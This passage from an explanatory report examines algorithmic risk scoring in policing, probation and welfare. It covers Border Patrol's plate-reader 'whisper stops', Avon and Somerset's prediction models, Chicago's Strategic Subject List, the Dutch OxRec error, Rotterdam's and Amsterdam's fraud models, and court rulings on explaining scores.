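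This null result concerns only whether the algorithm changed the racial mix of arrests compared with analysts in the same police force. If the analysts' patrols already led to too many arrests of Black residents, the trial would find no difference from an algorithm that did the same. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot determine from their study whether arrests were biased to begin with. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and arrests make up only 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public. Days were randomly assigned to the algorithm or the analysts, but the algorithm kept learning from all of them, so the trial could not isolate a feedback loop that builds up over years.

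The result is compatible with the Oakland simulation because the simulation used drug crimes, while the Los Angeles algorithm used burglaries and car crimes, whose records depend less on where police patrol. Brantingham and colleagues warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or offences that police have discretion to pursue. Officers have that discretion when they ticket drivers for speeding.

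Evidence from outside the trials is less reassuring. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied a large American jurisdiction where police patrolled forecast areas on every shift, using features of the policy to approximate an experiment. The extra police presence reduced serious property and violent crime, but it also had racially disproportionate effects on arrests, including those in traffic incidents.

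### Forecasts used to offer help

Forecasts about individuals can be precise enough to be useful but too imprecise to justify a penalty. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) used Chicago police records on almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 17% were shot, 106 times the rate for the average Chicagoan.

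About 415 of those 500 people were not shot, so more than four in five flags were false alarms. Recall was also very low. At the average rate, about 4,300 people in a city of about 2.7 million would be shot over the 18 months, and the 500 included only about 2% of them. But Heller and colleagues calculate that a programme that halved these people's risk would be worth up to $190,900 per person enrolled. It would prevent about eight shootings per 100 people, so the upper figure works out to more than $2 million per shooting prevented.

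On average, the predictions did not overstate risk for particular groups, and the predicted victims had almost the same demographic make-up as the actual victims. It probably helps that the model predicts gunshot wounds, which are much more likely than drug offences to be recorded regardless of where police patrol. Heller and colleagues still see legal, ethical and practical barriers to using the predictions for law enforcement, and recommend using them for social services.

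*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) evaluated READI Chicago, a programme that offered an 18-month job, cognitive behavioural therapy and other support to men at high risk of involvement in gun violence. An algorithm identified some of the 2,456 men in the trial, and people such as outreach workers referred others. The trial randomly offered places to some of the men, and 55% of those offered a place started the programme. The selected men were in great danger, with 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men in the control group over 20 months.

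The programme did not significantly change the trial's main outcome, an index combining three measures of serious violence. One of the three, arrests for shootings and homicides, fell by 65%, but chance remained a plausible explanation after adjusting for the testing of several outcomes.

Men whom outreach workers had referred did much better: their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and their victimisations by 43%, and both results held after the adjustment. Bhatt and colleagues had planned to examine this group before they saw the data, so the results are less likely to be due to chance. The gains were concentrated among referred men who also had high predicted risk, so the algorithm may work best alongside someone who knows the men. An outreach worker may be able to tell who is ready to take a job. The algorithm estimates only who is in danger, a limit that Wang and colleagues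 also saw in the surgery model.

A false positive in READI meant offering a job to a man who was not going to be shot, which is the kind of error Susser preferred to another police encounter. The man could also refuse the offer, which a driver cannot do with a fine or a stop. If the police could see the programme's list, however, the same score could bring him extra surveillance.

READI randomised an offer of help, and the trials in Shreveport, Los Angeles and Philadelphia randomised patrols of places, so none of them tested enforcement against people with high scores. Chicago's police list of likely shooters and victims did single out individuals, but *Predictions Put Into Practice* (2016) evaluated it with a quasi-experiment, without random assignment. A traffic authority could test enforcement against individuals by sending warning letters to a random half of the drivers with the highest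 scores and a random half of the drivers with the most past tickets. It could then use cameras to compare how much the letters reduced speeding in each group.

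## Drivers, suspects and benefit claimants scored in practice

Authorities have mostly started scoring individuals without running a trial first. Outsiders learn about the results from lawsuits, leaked messages, records requests and auditors. This evidence is patchier than a trial's, but it covers what officials did to the people a system flagged, which trials of patrol maps leave out.

### Border Patrol and the pretext stop

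The US Border Patrol runs the system closest to the example of a driver with a risk score. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes the system using court records, police documents and interviews with eight former officials. Roadside cameras photograph number plates, and software reads each plate number and records its location. An algorithm then flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents may tip off local police, who look for a traffic offence that gives them a legal reason to stop the car. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because the traffic offence hides the real reason from the driver and often from the courts.

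The agency sets its own criteria for suspicion, which have included driving on back roads, using a rental car and making a short trip to the border region. It hides some cameras in plastic roadwork barrels, and has placed at least one camera near Phoenix, more than 120 miles from Mexico. It can also use plate readers run by the Drug Enforcement Administration and by local police, some of whom bought theirs with federal grants. For a time it had access to at least 1,600 more readers in 22 states through the company Flock Safety, which told Tau and Burke that it had paused the arrangement.

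In February 2025, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving a pickup and trailer through Kingsville, Texas, for a small firm that carries parcels from immigrant communities in South Carolina to families in Mexico. A local officer stopped him for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. Police and court records show that Border Patrol had requested the stop and suggested that the truck might contain contraband. The officer questioned him about his route, which plate readers had recorded, and Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search. The officer found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. Gutierrez Lugo's supervisor said the money came from customers, who usually pay in cash. Prosecutors never charged him, and they eventually dropped their attempt to seize the cash and the truck. The firm's owner puts the legal bills at $20,000.

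The cameras in Říčany would not ticket a driver for going five miles an hour (about 8 km/h) over the limit. Gutierrez Lugo may well have been speeding, but many drivers speed, and his speed does not explain why the officer picked him. The stop also distorts the data somewhat, because it looks like ordinary speed enforcement, and a developer who later trained a model on Kingsville's traffic stops would treat it as evidence about who speeds.

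In the other well-documented case, Alek Schott, who lives in Houston, drove to Carrizo Springs for work in March 2022 and spent the night in a hotel about 80 miles from the border. Federal agents knew about the trip and the hotel, and that he had met a female colleague there in the morning. At Border Patrol's request, a Bexar County sheriff's deputy named Joel Babb stopped him on his way home and told him he had drifted over the line at the edge of the road. Schott's dashboard camera showed he had stayed in his lane.

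Babb questioned Schott and, when he refused a search, called for a drug dog. The Institute for Justice, the law firm that represents Schott, writes in *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search* that body-camera footage shows the dog's handler gesturing a split second before the dog jumped up at the truck. Three officers then searched the truck for nearly 40 minutes and found nothing. Babb told Schott during the stop that he gave warnings instead of tickets because he was really looking for smugglers. He later testified that under the Texas traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

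### How often the tips are right

After the search, Babb told Schott that "nine times out of ten, this is what happens". A former agent who worked on the plate-reader programme in California, however, told Tau and Burke that it found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another part of the border said he knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone.

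None of these is a measurement. Babb made his remark to a man whose truck he had just emptied, and he seems to have meant his searches in general, with or without a federal tip. The California agent didn't say how many stops his figure was based on, and it may owe more to his own skill at spotting smugglers than to the software. A success rate of 85% would also be extraordinary. If one vehicle in 1,000 on a smuggling route carried contraband and the system flagged 90% of those, 85% of flagged vehicles would carry contraband only if the system flagged no more than about one in 6,300 innocent drivers. Texas officers of all kinds searched nearly 380,000 vehicles in 2022 and found contraband less than half of the time, according to the Institute for Justice.

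Border Patrol could settle the question by counting its tips and recording what came of each. New York's police had to fill in a form for every street stop, so Goel and colleagues could measure how often the stops found a weapon. The record of a whisper stop shows a traffic offence and perhaps a vague phrase about the tip, such as "subsequent to prior knowledge", which Babb testified he usually wrote. Former officials told Tau and Burke that Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing where its plate readers were and how it used them. If that happened often, even some of the successful stops would be missing from the court records.

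It is also unclear how much the algorithm contributes. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the parent agency, calls its software the Conveyance Monitoring and Predictive Recognition System. According to CBP's budget request, the system compares plates with lists of wanted vehicles and helps to identify travel patterns that indicate crime. Former officials say the software flags an unusual "pattern of life" for a person to inspect. Tau and Burke could not find out how it defines an odd route or a quick turnaround. These descriptions fit either a trained model or a hand-written rule, such as "less than 24 hours in the border region". Biometric Update's *Border Patrol’s monitoring of US drivers raises privacy concerns* found mentions of the system in various government filings, but apparently no privacy assessment devoted to it.

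In Schott's case, it is unclear whether software flagged the truck first or the person who sent the tip looked up its movements and drew his own conclusion. The tip reached Babb through a WhatsApp group of federal agents and Texas deputies. According to *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff’s Illegal AI Spying Scheme* (Charles, 2026), Babb knew the sender only as "Kiki" and believed that he worked at an intelligence centre in Laredo. In 2025 messages from the same group, agents and deputies traded suspicions based on little more than a quick trip to the border and back. One former official called the whole system a more sophisticated version of the hunches that agents used to form in the field.

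The tips also differ from the predictions that Wang and colleagues criticise, because agents want to know what a truck contains now, not what its driver will do next year. The New York model of street stops also predicted something about the present, but it could use what an officer had seen at close range. A short trip to the border is weaker evidence because so many people have an ordinary reason to make one.

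### From routes to bank records

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that Border Patrol also uses information about people's money. It described units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which give local police the names of drivers who are not suspected of any specific crime. 404 Media identified teams in the sectors around Spokane, near Canada, and Laredo, near Mexico. CBP would not say whether its other 18 sectors have them, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*.

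The reporters learned of the units from the case of Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana in May. A Border Patrol analyst had looked at Olson's criminal history and at what the analyst called "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". The analyst told the Montana Highway Patrol, and a sergeant stopped Olson for an obstructed number plate. Police charged Olson with driving under the influence and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* reports that the marijuana products in the car came from Olson's job at a licensed cannabis farm in California and that he was taking them home to Wisconsin.

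This tip was a success by the agency's standard, since the car did contain drugs. But a success rate cannot be calculated from one case, and this one came to light because Olson received the analyst's statement explaining the stop. Drivers whom police search and release have no court case, so they receive no such statement. The statement describes a named analyst searching databases but does not show whether a model had scored Olson beforehand, and the word "predictive" in a unit's name is not evidence that it uses machine learning.

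CBP told the Associated Press that its use of plate readers follows "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework" as well as federal law and the constitution, and that it does not discuss operational details for national security reasons. It gave 404 Media a similar answer about financial data. Some secrecy is reasonable, because smugglers who knew the criteria would change their routes. But this does not justify withholding how many tips the agency sends and how many lead to contraband, because those totals would not help smugglers choose a route.

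Schott sued Bexar County, its sheriff and two deputies in 2023. On 28 September 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, a federal jury found the county liable and awarded him $76, apparently a dollar for each minute of the stop. Fox (2026), in *Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause*, sees the verdict as an indictment of mass surveillance, but the jury's grounds were narrower. According to Putman (2026), in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, the verdict centred on evidence that Schott had not committed the traffic violation and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. No federal agency was a defendant, so the verdict does not require Border Patrol to change how it flags drivers. It also offers little help to someone like Gutierrez Lugo, whom the officer accused of a real but trivial offence. Senator Edward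 Markey wrote to the agency in November 2025 demanding details of the programme, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025).

### Avon and Somerset's league table

Avon and Somerset Police, whose area includes the English city of Bristol, has released far more about its models than Border Patrol has, though mostly in response to records requests. In *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess count at least 23 models, which estimated who would commit burglary, miss a court date, go missing or suffer domestic abuse, among other things. WIRED conducted the investigation jointly with Liberty Investigates, whose parent organisation, Liberty, supports a legal challenge to the force.

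Much of the work began with the Think Family Database, which the force and Bristol City Council launched in 2016. It covers almost half a million people and includes police intelligence, mental health records, housing status, teenage pregnancies and free school meals. Officials relied on laws that let public bodies share data to protect children, so they did not ask for consent. A separate program, the Offender Management App, was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people, and one senior officer spoke of a "league table" of the area's most dangerous criminals.

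The force gave the reporters more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models, covering 2017 to 2024. The reporters asked the auditing firm Eticas to review the scores, and Eticas concluded that most of the models had low precision. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten people the burglary model flagged went on to offend. Several models' results shifted sharply from one period to another, which Eticas considered a sign of poor management.

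The force replied that it had never deployed the burglary model. A spokesperson said its automated audits had kept testing the model because nobody deleted the file when the force decided not to use it. If that is true, the force rejected a bad model, as a careful developer should, and the 10% figure is not evidence that the model harmed anyone.

The force does use the offender model. According to its audit data from July 2025, the model flags one in three of the people who go on to offend, and one in four of the people it flags do not go on to offend. If 3,000 of the people scored later offended, the model would flag about 1,000 of them and miss the other 2,000. It would also flag about 330 people who did not offend.

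A precision of 75% is high for a tool of this kind, but the base rate is probably high too, because the app scores only people the force has linked to an offence in the past two years. The outcome is presumably a new entry in police records, so if high scores lead police to watch people more closely, the extra entries that result could also inflate the figure.

John Pegram, who leads a police accountability group in Bristol, has been trying to learn what the app holds about him. He was convicted of assault for striking an officer at an anti-fascist protest in 2017. The officer seemed to concede that it was an accident. The force at first refused to tell Pegram anything. After he hired solicitors, it confirmed that he was on the app, and in 2025 it said he had a profile but no score. He still does not know what else the profile contains or whether it affects how officers treat him. In July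 2025 his lawyers notified the force that he intended to bring a legal challenge.

### Two models that social workers stopped trusting

Two of the force's other models scored children, one for risk of sexual exploitation and the other for risk of criminal exploitation. The charity Barnardo's supplied anonymised data on 1,000 children known to have suffered sexual abuse, and the first model looked for children with similar characteristics. A child scored higher for persistent absence from school, mental health concerns, or links to people the system rated as victims or likely abusers.

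At first the models were of little use. Gary Davies, who ran the council's side of the project, recalls that social workers were already dealing with most of the children with the highest scores. Then the models got worse. The force wanted one method for all five council areas it polices but could not get the other councils' data, so it dropped Bristol's and used only its own. Police records cover victims and suspects but contain little about school or family life. One member of staff noticed that people who had been victims of sexual offences in the past month scored lower than burglars. Others found that children they knew to be vulnerable had disappeared from the lists.

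Council staff judged the models "not fit for operational use" and had stopped using them by June 2023. Social Finance, a non-profit that independently reviewed the project, found that the database helped child-protection staff respond sooner, but considered the risk scores the weakest part of the project. The reviewers could not test the models because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Neither the council nor the police appears to have recorded the decision to stop using the models.

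Davies says the scores did little harm because his staff neither understood nor valued them. Debbie Watson, a professor at the University of Bristol who has studied the project since 2022, believes they seriously affected some young people. Neither can prove their claim without records. The episode shows how a model can fail without any change to its method. Someone swapped the inputs, and social workers who knew the children noticed the failure.

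The force says that it scores each model's performance, updates or switches off those with problems, and has a subject expert review each one before use. It is now looking for an independent reviewer. Its safeguards so far have been weak. In 2016 its ethics committee advised it to ensure there was no bias and to tell the public what it was doing, but the committee does not seem to have discussed prediction after 2017. A dedicated ethics group has never met because, according to the force, no model has raised a potential ethical issue. To check for bias, the force compared the average scores of white people and people of colour and found no significant difference. Eticas objected that this comparison does not test for discrimination. Two groups can have the same average score while the model wrongly flags many more people in one of them.

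These habits matter beyond Bristol because British officials want more such tools. Andy Marsh, who was the force's chief constable when it expanded its models, now heads the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales. He has said that the college is examining around 100 AI tools already in use, including some for predictive policing, and that it will evaluate them rigorously and spread the ones that work "like wildfire". Some of these tools may score individuals. In its January 2026 white paper on police reform, the government promised £115 million over three years for AI in policing, including a national centre called Police.AI to test tools and help forces adopt them. It also plans to produce a map by 2030 that forecasts where crime will occur. Kent Police, the first British force to try predictive policing, gave up the PredPol software after finding it "challenging"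 to show that it reduced crime.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police had their Strategic Subject List evaluated. Its first versions looked for people who had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim. Later versions gave people scores of up to 500. A young age at the latest arrest raised a score most, and other factors included arrests for violence, drugs and weapons, and the number of times the person had been shot.

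Police officers, often with a social worker, visited some people on the list to warn them about the consequences of violence and offer help. One of the first was Robert McDaniel, who had no record of violence. In 2013 officers told him that he was likely to shoot someone or be shot. He told The Verge, which published his story in 2021, that neighbours saw the visit and took him for an informer, and that gunmen later shot him on two occasions because of this. Nobody can verify the motive. If he was right, the warning helped cause the violence the list had predicted, and an evaluator would have counted the prediction as correct.

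*Predictions Put Into Practice*, a RAND study, compared the 426 people on the list in 2013 with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and the researchers suspected that officers used them as leads after a shooting. Alternatively, people on the list may have committed more shootings than the comparison group, since matching on police records can miss an active feud. Only three of the 405 people killed in the following year were on the list.

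The police replied that RAND had tested an early version and that later ones were much better. In 2016 they said that more than 70% of the people shot that year had been on the list. That figure means little without the length of the list. Data the city published in 2017 contained scores for almost 400,000 people, and a list that long will include most victims even if its risk rankings are poor.

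In a January 2020 advisory, the city's inspector general found the later versions little better run. The scores were unreliable, and officers lacked proper training in their use. The department had weak controls over who could see the scores, inside the police and outside, and no long-term plan for maintaining the models. Because the models counted arrests, a person could also suffer consequences from an arrest that never led to a conviction. The police had already stopped using the list in November 2019. Much of what went wrong happened after the computer had produced the names. Heller and colleagues later showed that records from the same city can identify a small group in extreme danger, so the list's failure does not prove that the task was impossible.

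### A calculation error in Dutch probation

OxRec, short for Oxford Risk of Recidivism, had stronger scientific support than the other tools here. Researchers at Oxford developed it using data on more than 47,000 released prisoners in Sweden, published the method and tested it again on Dutch records. It is a short, transparent formula that combines facts such as age, previous violence, employment and drug use into a probability of reoffending. The Dutch probation services built it into the assessments they write for prosecutors and courts, where a high score can weigh in favour of closer supervision or against release.

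In 2026 the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security reported that the probation services' version gave the wrong result in about a quarter of cases. One reason was that the formulas for prisoners and for people not in prison had been swapped by mistake. The inspectorate also objected to the use of income and neighbourhood, which can be proxies for ethnic background. Gijs van Dijck, a law professor at Maastricht, had raised the same objection in 2020.

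The probation services stopped using OxRec after the report. A probation officer always made the final assessment and could depart from the score, but that is at best a partial defence of the tool's use. An officer who thinks a score looks too low cannot tell whether the score is correct or the tool is faulty, and officers had used OxRec for years without discovering the error.

The Oxford research would not have revealed the mistake either, because a held-out test checks a formula as its authors wrote it, and the mistake arose when others put the formula into software. Anyone with the published formula and a few real cases could have found the fault in an afternoon by calculating the scores by hand. An interpretable model makes such a check possible, but an authority still has to assign someone to do it.

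### Rotterdam's fraud scores

Dutch cities pay welfare benefits and investigate claimants they suspect of breaking the rules. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its about 30,000 recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and described it in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), so its workings are unusually well known.

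The model used 315 features of each claimant, including age, sex, ability in Dutch, past relationships and caseworkers' opinions of them. It was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations and combined hundreds of decision trees, so the effect of one feature depended on many others. The city called in people with high scores for investigations that could involve questions about their bank statements and private lives and end with the loss of benefits.

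The reporters changed one feature at a time and found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch. Experts who examined its predictions also judged them poor. Part of the problem was that the label treated any investigation that found a breach of the rules as a success, whether the claimant had cheated or had filled in a form wrongly. People who struggle with Dutch are likely to make more mistakes on Dutch forms. To reduce such mistakes, the city could have offered these claimants help with the forms instead of investigating them.

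Rotterdam's own audit office warned about the risk of bias in 2021, and the city stopped using the model that year because it could not rule bias out. It later gave the reporters the code, the trained model and data, which other cities they approached would not do. This openness made Rotterdam the best-known example of a practice it had already given up and that less open authorities may have continued.

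### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair version

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Guo, Geiger and Braun describe the attempt in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city's model, Smart Check, was designed to screen new welfare applications and flag those that deserved a closer look before the city paid anything. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the incorrect applications and treat groups equally.

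The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model in which a person can see how much each feature adds to a score. They limited it to 15 features and left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes and other obvious proxies. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, paid outside consultants to review it and consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. Many council members opposed the idea, however fair the model, because it treated applicants as suspects.

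The first version of the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people, although it had no information about nationality. The developers responded by giving some past cases more weight in the training data and others less, which nearly removed the gap in tests on past records. They had chosen to measure bias by how often people in each group were wrongly flagged for investigation, much as ProPublica had looked at defendants wrongly rated as risky.

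The city then tried Smart Check on almost 1,600 real applications between April and July 2023. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications with problems. The city ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000 and a further €35,000 on consultants, and left caseworkers to decide which applicants to flag.

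The reversal may have occurred because the people who applied in those months differed from those in the old investigations, so weights suited to the old data overcorrected. Chance could also explain some of the gap between groups, because the pilot was small. The comparison with caseworkers is more damaging, because a tool that leads to more investigations for no extra benefit fails to meet the city's own goals, even if its errors fall equally on everyone.

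Amsterdam did what critics of these systems usually ask for. It set its goals in advance, tested the model on real applicants before relying on it, and stopped when the model did not meet those goals. Supporters of prediction can fairly say that one pilot with 15 features does not rule out a better model. They might add that going back to caseworkers does not guarantee fairness, since caseworkers have their own biases, which nobody can correct by reweighting.

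### Which systems come to light

These cases became public because Schott had a dashboard camera, Pegram had a suspicion and a solicitor, and Rotterdam had an audit office. Few people would have sued over a tool that picked the right cases, or requested its records. These cases therefore cannot show what share of scoring systems fail, and counting them would probably give too high a figure. But secrecy also hides some failures, which makes the count too low. A driver whom police search and release after a whisper stop will usually think he was unlucky, and his case never enters any record. Schott guesses that there are a thousand such people for every one who sues, but he has no way of knowing.

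Avon and Somerset's 13 models come closer to a fair sample, because the force released results for both good and bad models. Most had low precision. They still come from one force, and low precision is easier to accept in a model that finds missing people than in one that picks out suspects. Most of these records also don't include what officials would have done without a score. Amsterdam made that comparison and published the result. Border Patrol could make it too, by having local police stop some cars at random on the same roads and counting how often each kind of stop finds contraband. However, the drivers stopped at random would also have reason to complain.

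## Explanation, challenge and the law

A driver's risk score is rarely checked against what she goes on to do. If the authority takes away her licence because of the score, nobody will find out whether she would have sped. She has to dispute the score itself, so she needs to know how the model reached it. A weather forecast is useful even if nobody understands the program that produced it, because forecasters can compare it with the next day's weather and nobody is accused of anything if it is wrong.

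A car owner can dispute a traffic camera's reading with evidence about the timer, the number plate or who was driving. If she is penalized because of an unexplained score, she can't tell whether to correct her address, contest an old ticket or argue that the model is bad.

In 2016, New York State refused parole to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation, after he received a poor score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, according to the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler. Rodríguez discovered that one answer on his questionnaire was wrong, but he could not show how much the mistake had changed his score because the company that made COMPAS kept the weights secret.

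### Secrecy, complexity and approximate explanations

A model can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complex for anyone to follow, and the remedies differ. The known obstacle with COMPAS is secrecy. Its maker says that most of the 137 questionnaire items do not affect the risk scores, so the formula may be fairly short, and publishing it might have let Rodríguez recalculate his score. Rotterdam's welfare model used hundreds of decision trees, which made it too complex to follow. Reporters who had the code could run altered cases through it, but a claimant answering a letter by a deadline could not have worked out why her score was high.

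Developers of complex models often explain the results afterwards. One common method is to train a second, simple model to imitate the first, and present the simple model's rule as the reason for each result. Suppose a complex model scores 1,000 drivers, and the rule "flag anyone with two or more tickets" gives the same result for 900 of them. The other 100 would get a false reason. Some of the 900 might too, because two models can produce the same result for different reasons. For example, the complex model may have flagged a driver with two tickets because of her postcode. If she got one of the tickets overturned, her score might not change.

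### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to such explanations in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that an explanation that was always faithful to the model could replace it, and that nobody knows when to trust one that is sometimes unfaithful. She proposed using a model that people can read instead, and claimed that this usually reduces accuracy little or not at all when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests, rather than raw images or sound.

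Rudin's best-known example is a rule list that a computer derived from the Broward County records. It predicts a new arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else and is about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check the result in seconds and can show that an error changed the prediction, for example if a clerk recorded four prior offences instead of three.

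Rudin also gave a reason to expect this result elsewhere. On many datasets, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate, as Marx and colleagues found with COMPAS, and there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. Most of the evidence on rearrest fits this claim, since plain regressions predict it about as well as more complex methods. But a simple model can still perform worse than a complex one. Police using the New York checklist for street stops would have needed about a third more stops than with the full model to find half of the weapons.

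In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue that black-box models do worse than readable ones in criminal justice, because the data are full of errors that lawyers and judges can detect only if they can follow the model. Courts have often let the government keep a model secret on the assumption that secrecy or complexity makes it more accurate. Without that assumption, Garrett and Rudin see no good reason to limit a defendant's rights. They don't argue that courts should use AI, but they want courts to presume that any AI used in a criminal case must be a "glass box", which everyone in the courtroom can understand, and to make the government justify any exception.

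Supporters of disclosure find their best evidence in DNA analysis. New York City's medical examiner used its own software to work out whose DNA was in a mixed sample. A federal judge, unusually, ordered the office to disclose the source code. Experts then found problems with the software's accuracy, and the office later stopped using it. Other courts have refused such requests. A Pennsylvania appeals court protected the code of a rival program, partly because the company could not sell the program if the code were freely available. New York's highest court accepted validation studies in which the developer had taken part, and required the defence to show a "particularized" need to see the code. These programs analyse physical evidence rather than predict conduct, so a laboratory can at least test them on samples from known people. Nobody can test a prediction of one driver's risk of speeding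 next year in that way, so access to the model is more important.

### Replies to Rudin

Richard Berk, a statistician and criminologist who built forecasting models for Philadelphia's probation department, puts accuracy first. Berk and Justin Bleich argued in 2013 that simple and complex methods forecast about equally well when the pattern in the data is simple, but that complex methods can do much better when it is complex. An agency may not know beforehand which situation it faces. If the outcome is murder, even a small gain in accuracy could save lives, so a probation office might reasonably choose a more accurate method over a formula that everyone can read.

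An agency can test part of this disagreement by training both kinds of model on its own records. Strong evidence of a real gain could rebut Garrett and Rudin's presumption, which therefore allows for Berk's case. An exception would be harder to justify for speeding, where a missed prediction does less harm and a camera can catch the driver anyway.

A milder defence of machine judgment is that human explanations can be unreliable, whereas a model can at least be tested. An officer may think of a reason for a stop afterwards, and Alek Schott's dashboard camera contradicted the reason a Texas deputy gave for stopping him. A black-box model can be tested on thousands of invented drivers who differ only in postcode, which nobody can do with an officer. But this testing requires access to the model, and it helps researchers more than the driver, who can question the officer in court but not the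 model.

Officials often object to publishing a rule because people would game it. That risk depends on which features the rule uses. A driver can lower a score based on speeding tickets by slowing down, which is what the authority wants, but if the score uses her postcode, she can register her car at another address and keep speeding. So a rule that officials are afraid to publish may rely on features that have little to do with the offence. Smuggling is a harder case, because smugglers can change their routes without giving up smuggling.

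A model can be readable without being fair. Rudin's rule list makes the same prediction for an 18-year-old man with no prior offences as for a man with ten, but a different one for an 18-year-old woman with no prior offences. Burgess's parole table of the 1920s was also easy to read, and it included a category for ne'er-do-wells. A readable model lets the person affected see what to object to, but whether the objection succeeds depends on the law.

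### Court rulings on scores

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge, who had seen a COMPAS report that rated Loomis high-risk, gave him six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not check the score because its method was secret, and that the tool rated him as a member of a group and took his sex into account.

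In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that he could check his own answers and the public records behind the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that every report must warn them of the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its weights. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Rodríguez's experience shows the weakness in the Wisconsin court's reasoning, because he checked his answers and found a mistake, but could not make use of it without the weights. The warnings are not much help to judges, because they do not indicate how much to discount the score.

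A Dutch court was less tolerant of secrecy. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind System Risk Indication, or SyRI, violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI let authorities combine records on matters such as work, debts, housing and benefits to flag people for possible fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, even to the court, arguing that fraudsters could adapt to them. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the authorities did not have to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The authorities had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods, and the court could not check whether the system discriminated. The ruling did not forbid risk scoring as such, and Rotterdam went on using its own fraud model until 2021.

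The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with machine learning more directly in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The case concerned an EU directive that lets police compare airline booking data with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human review. It added that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy in court. Staff also had to review every match. In 2018 and 2019 they had cleared about five in six of the people flagged, so the automated step had a precision of about 17%.

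The judgment interprets one directive and does not bind a traffic authority that uses other data. It is also arguable whether the judgment covers a model that developers train once and then freeze, because such a model no longer changes its own criteria. The court's concern about remedies still applies to a frozen model if nobody can understand how it reaches its results.

Two later judgments concern credit scores, but their reasoning applies to other scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score to a rejected customer, and the bank would be unable to. An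 authority that suspends nearly every driver who scores above a threshold therefore could not avoid the rules by having a clerk sign each letter. The GDPR allows such automated decisions only on limited grounds, such as when a law that contains safeguards authorizes them.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against her right to know.

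A driver might be told that she would have kept her licence with one fewer ticket. Unlike the imitation rule, this explanation can be exactly true of a black-box model, because the authority can change the number of tickets and run the model again. She could use it to decide what to contest. But it would not show whether that ticket should have counted so heavily, and another equally accurate model might have produced a different explanation.

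### The EU ban on predicting crime from a profile

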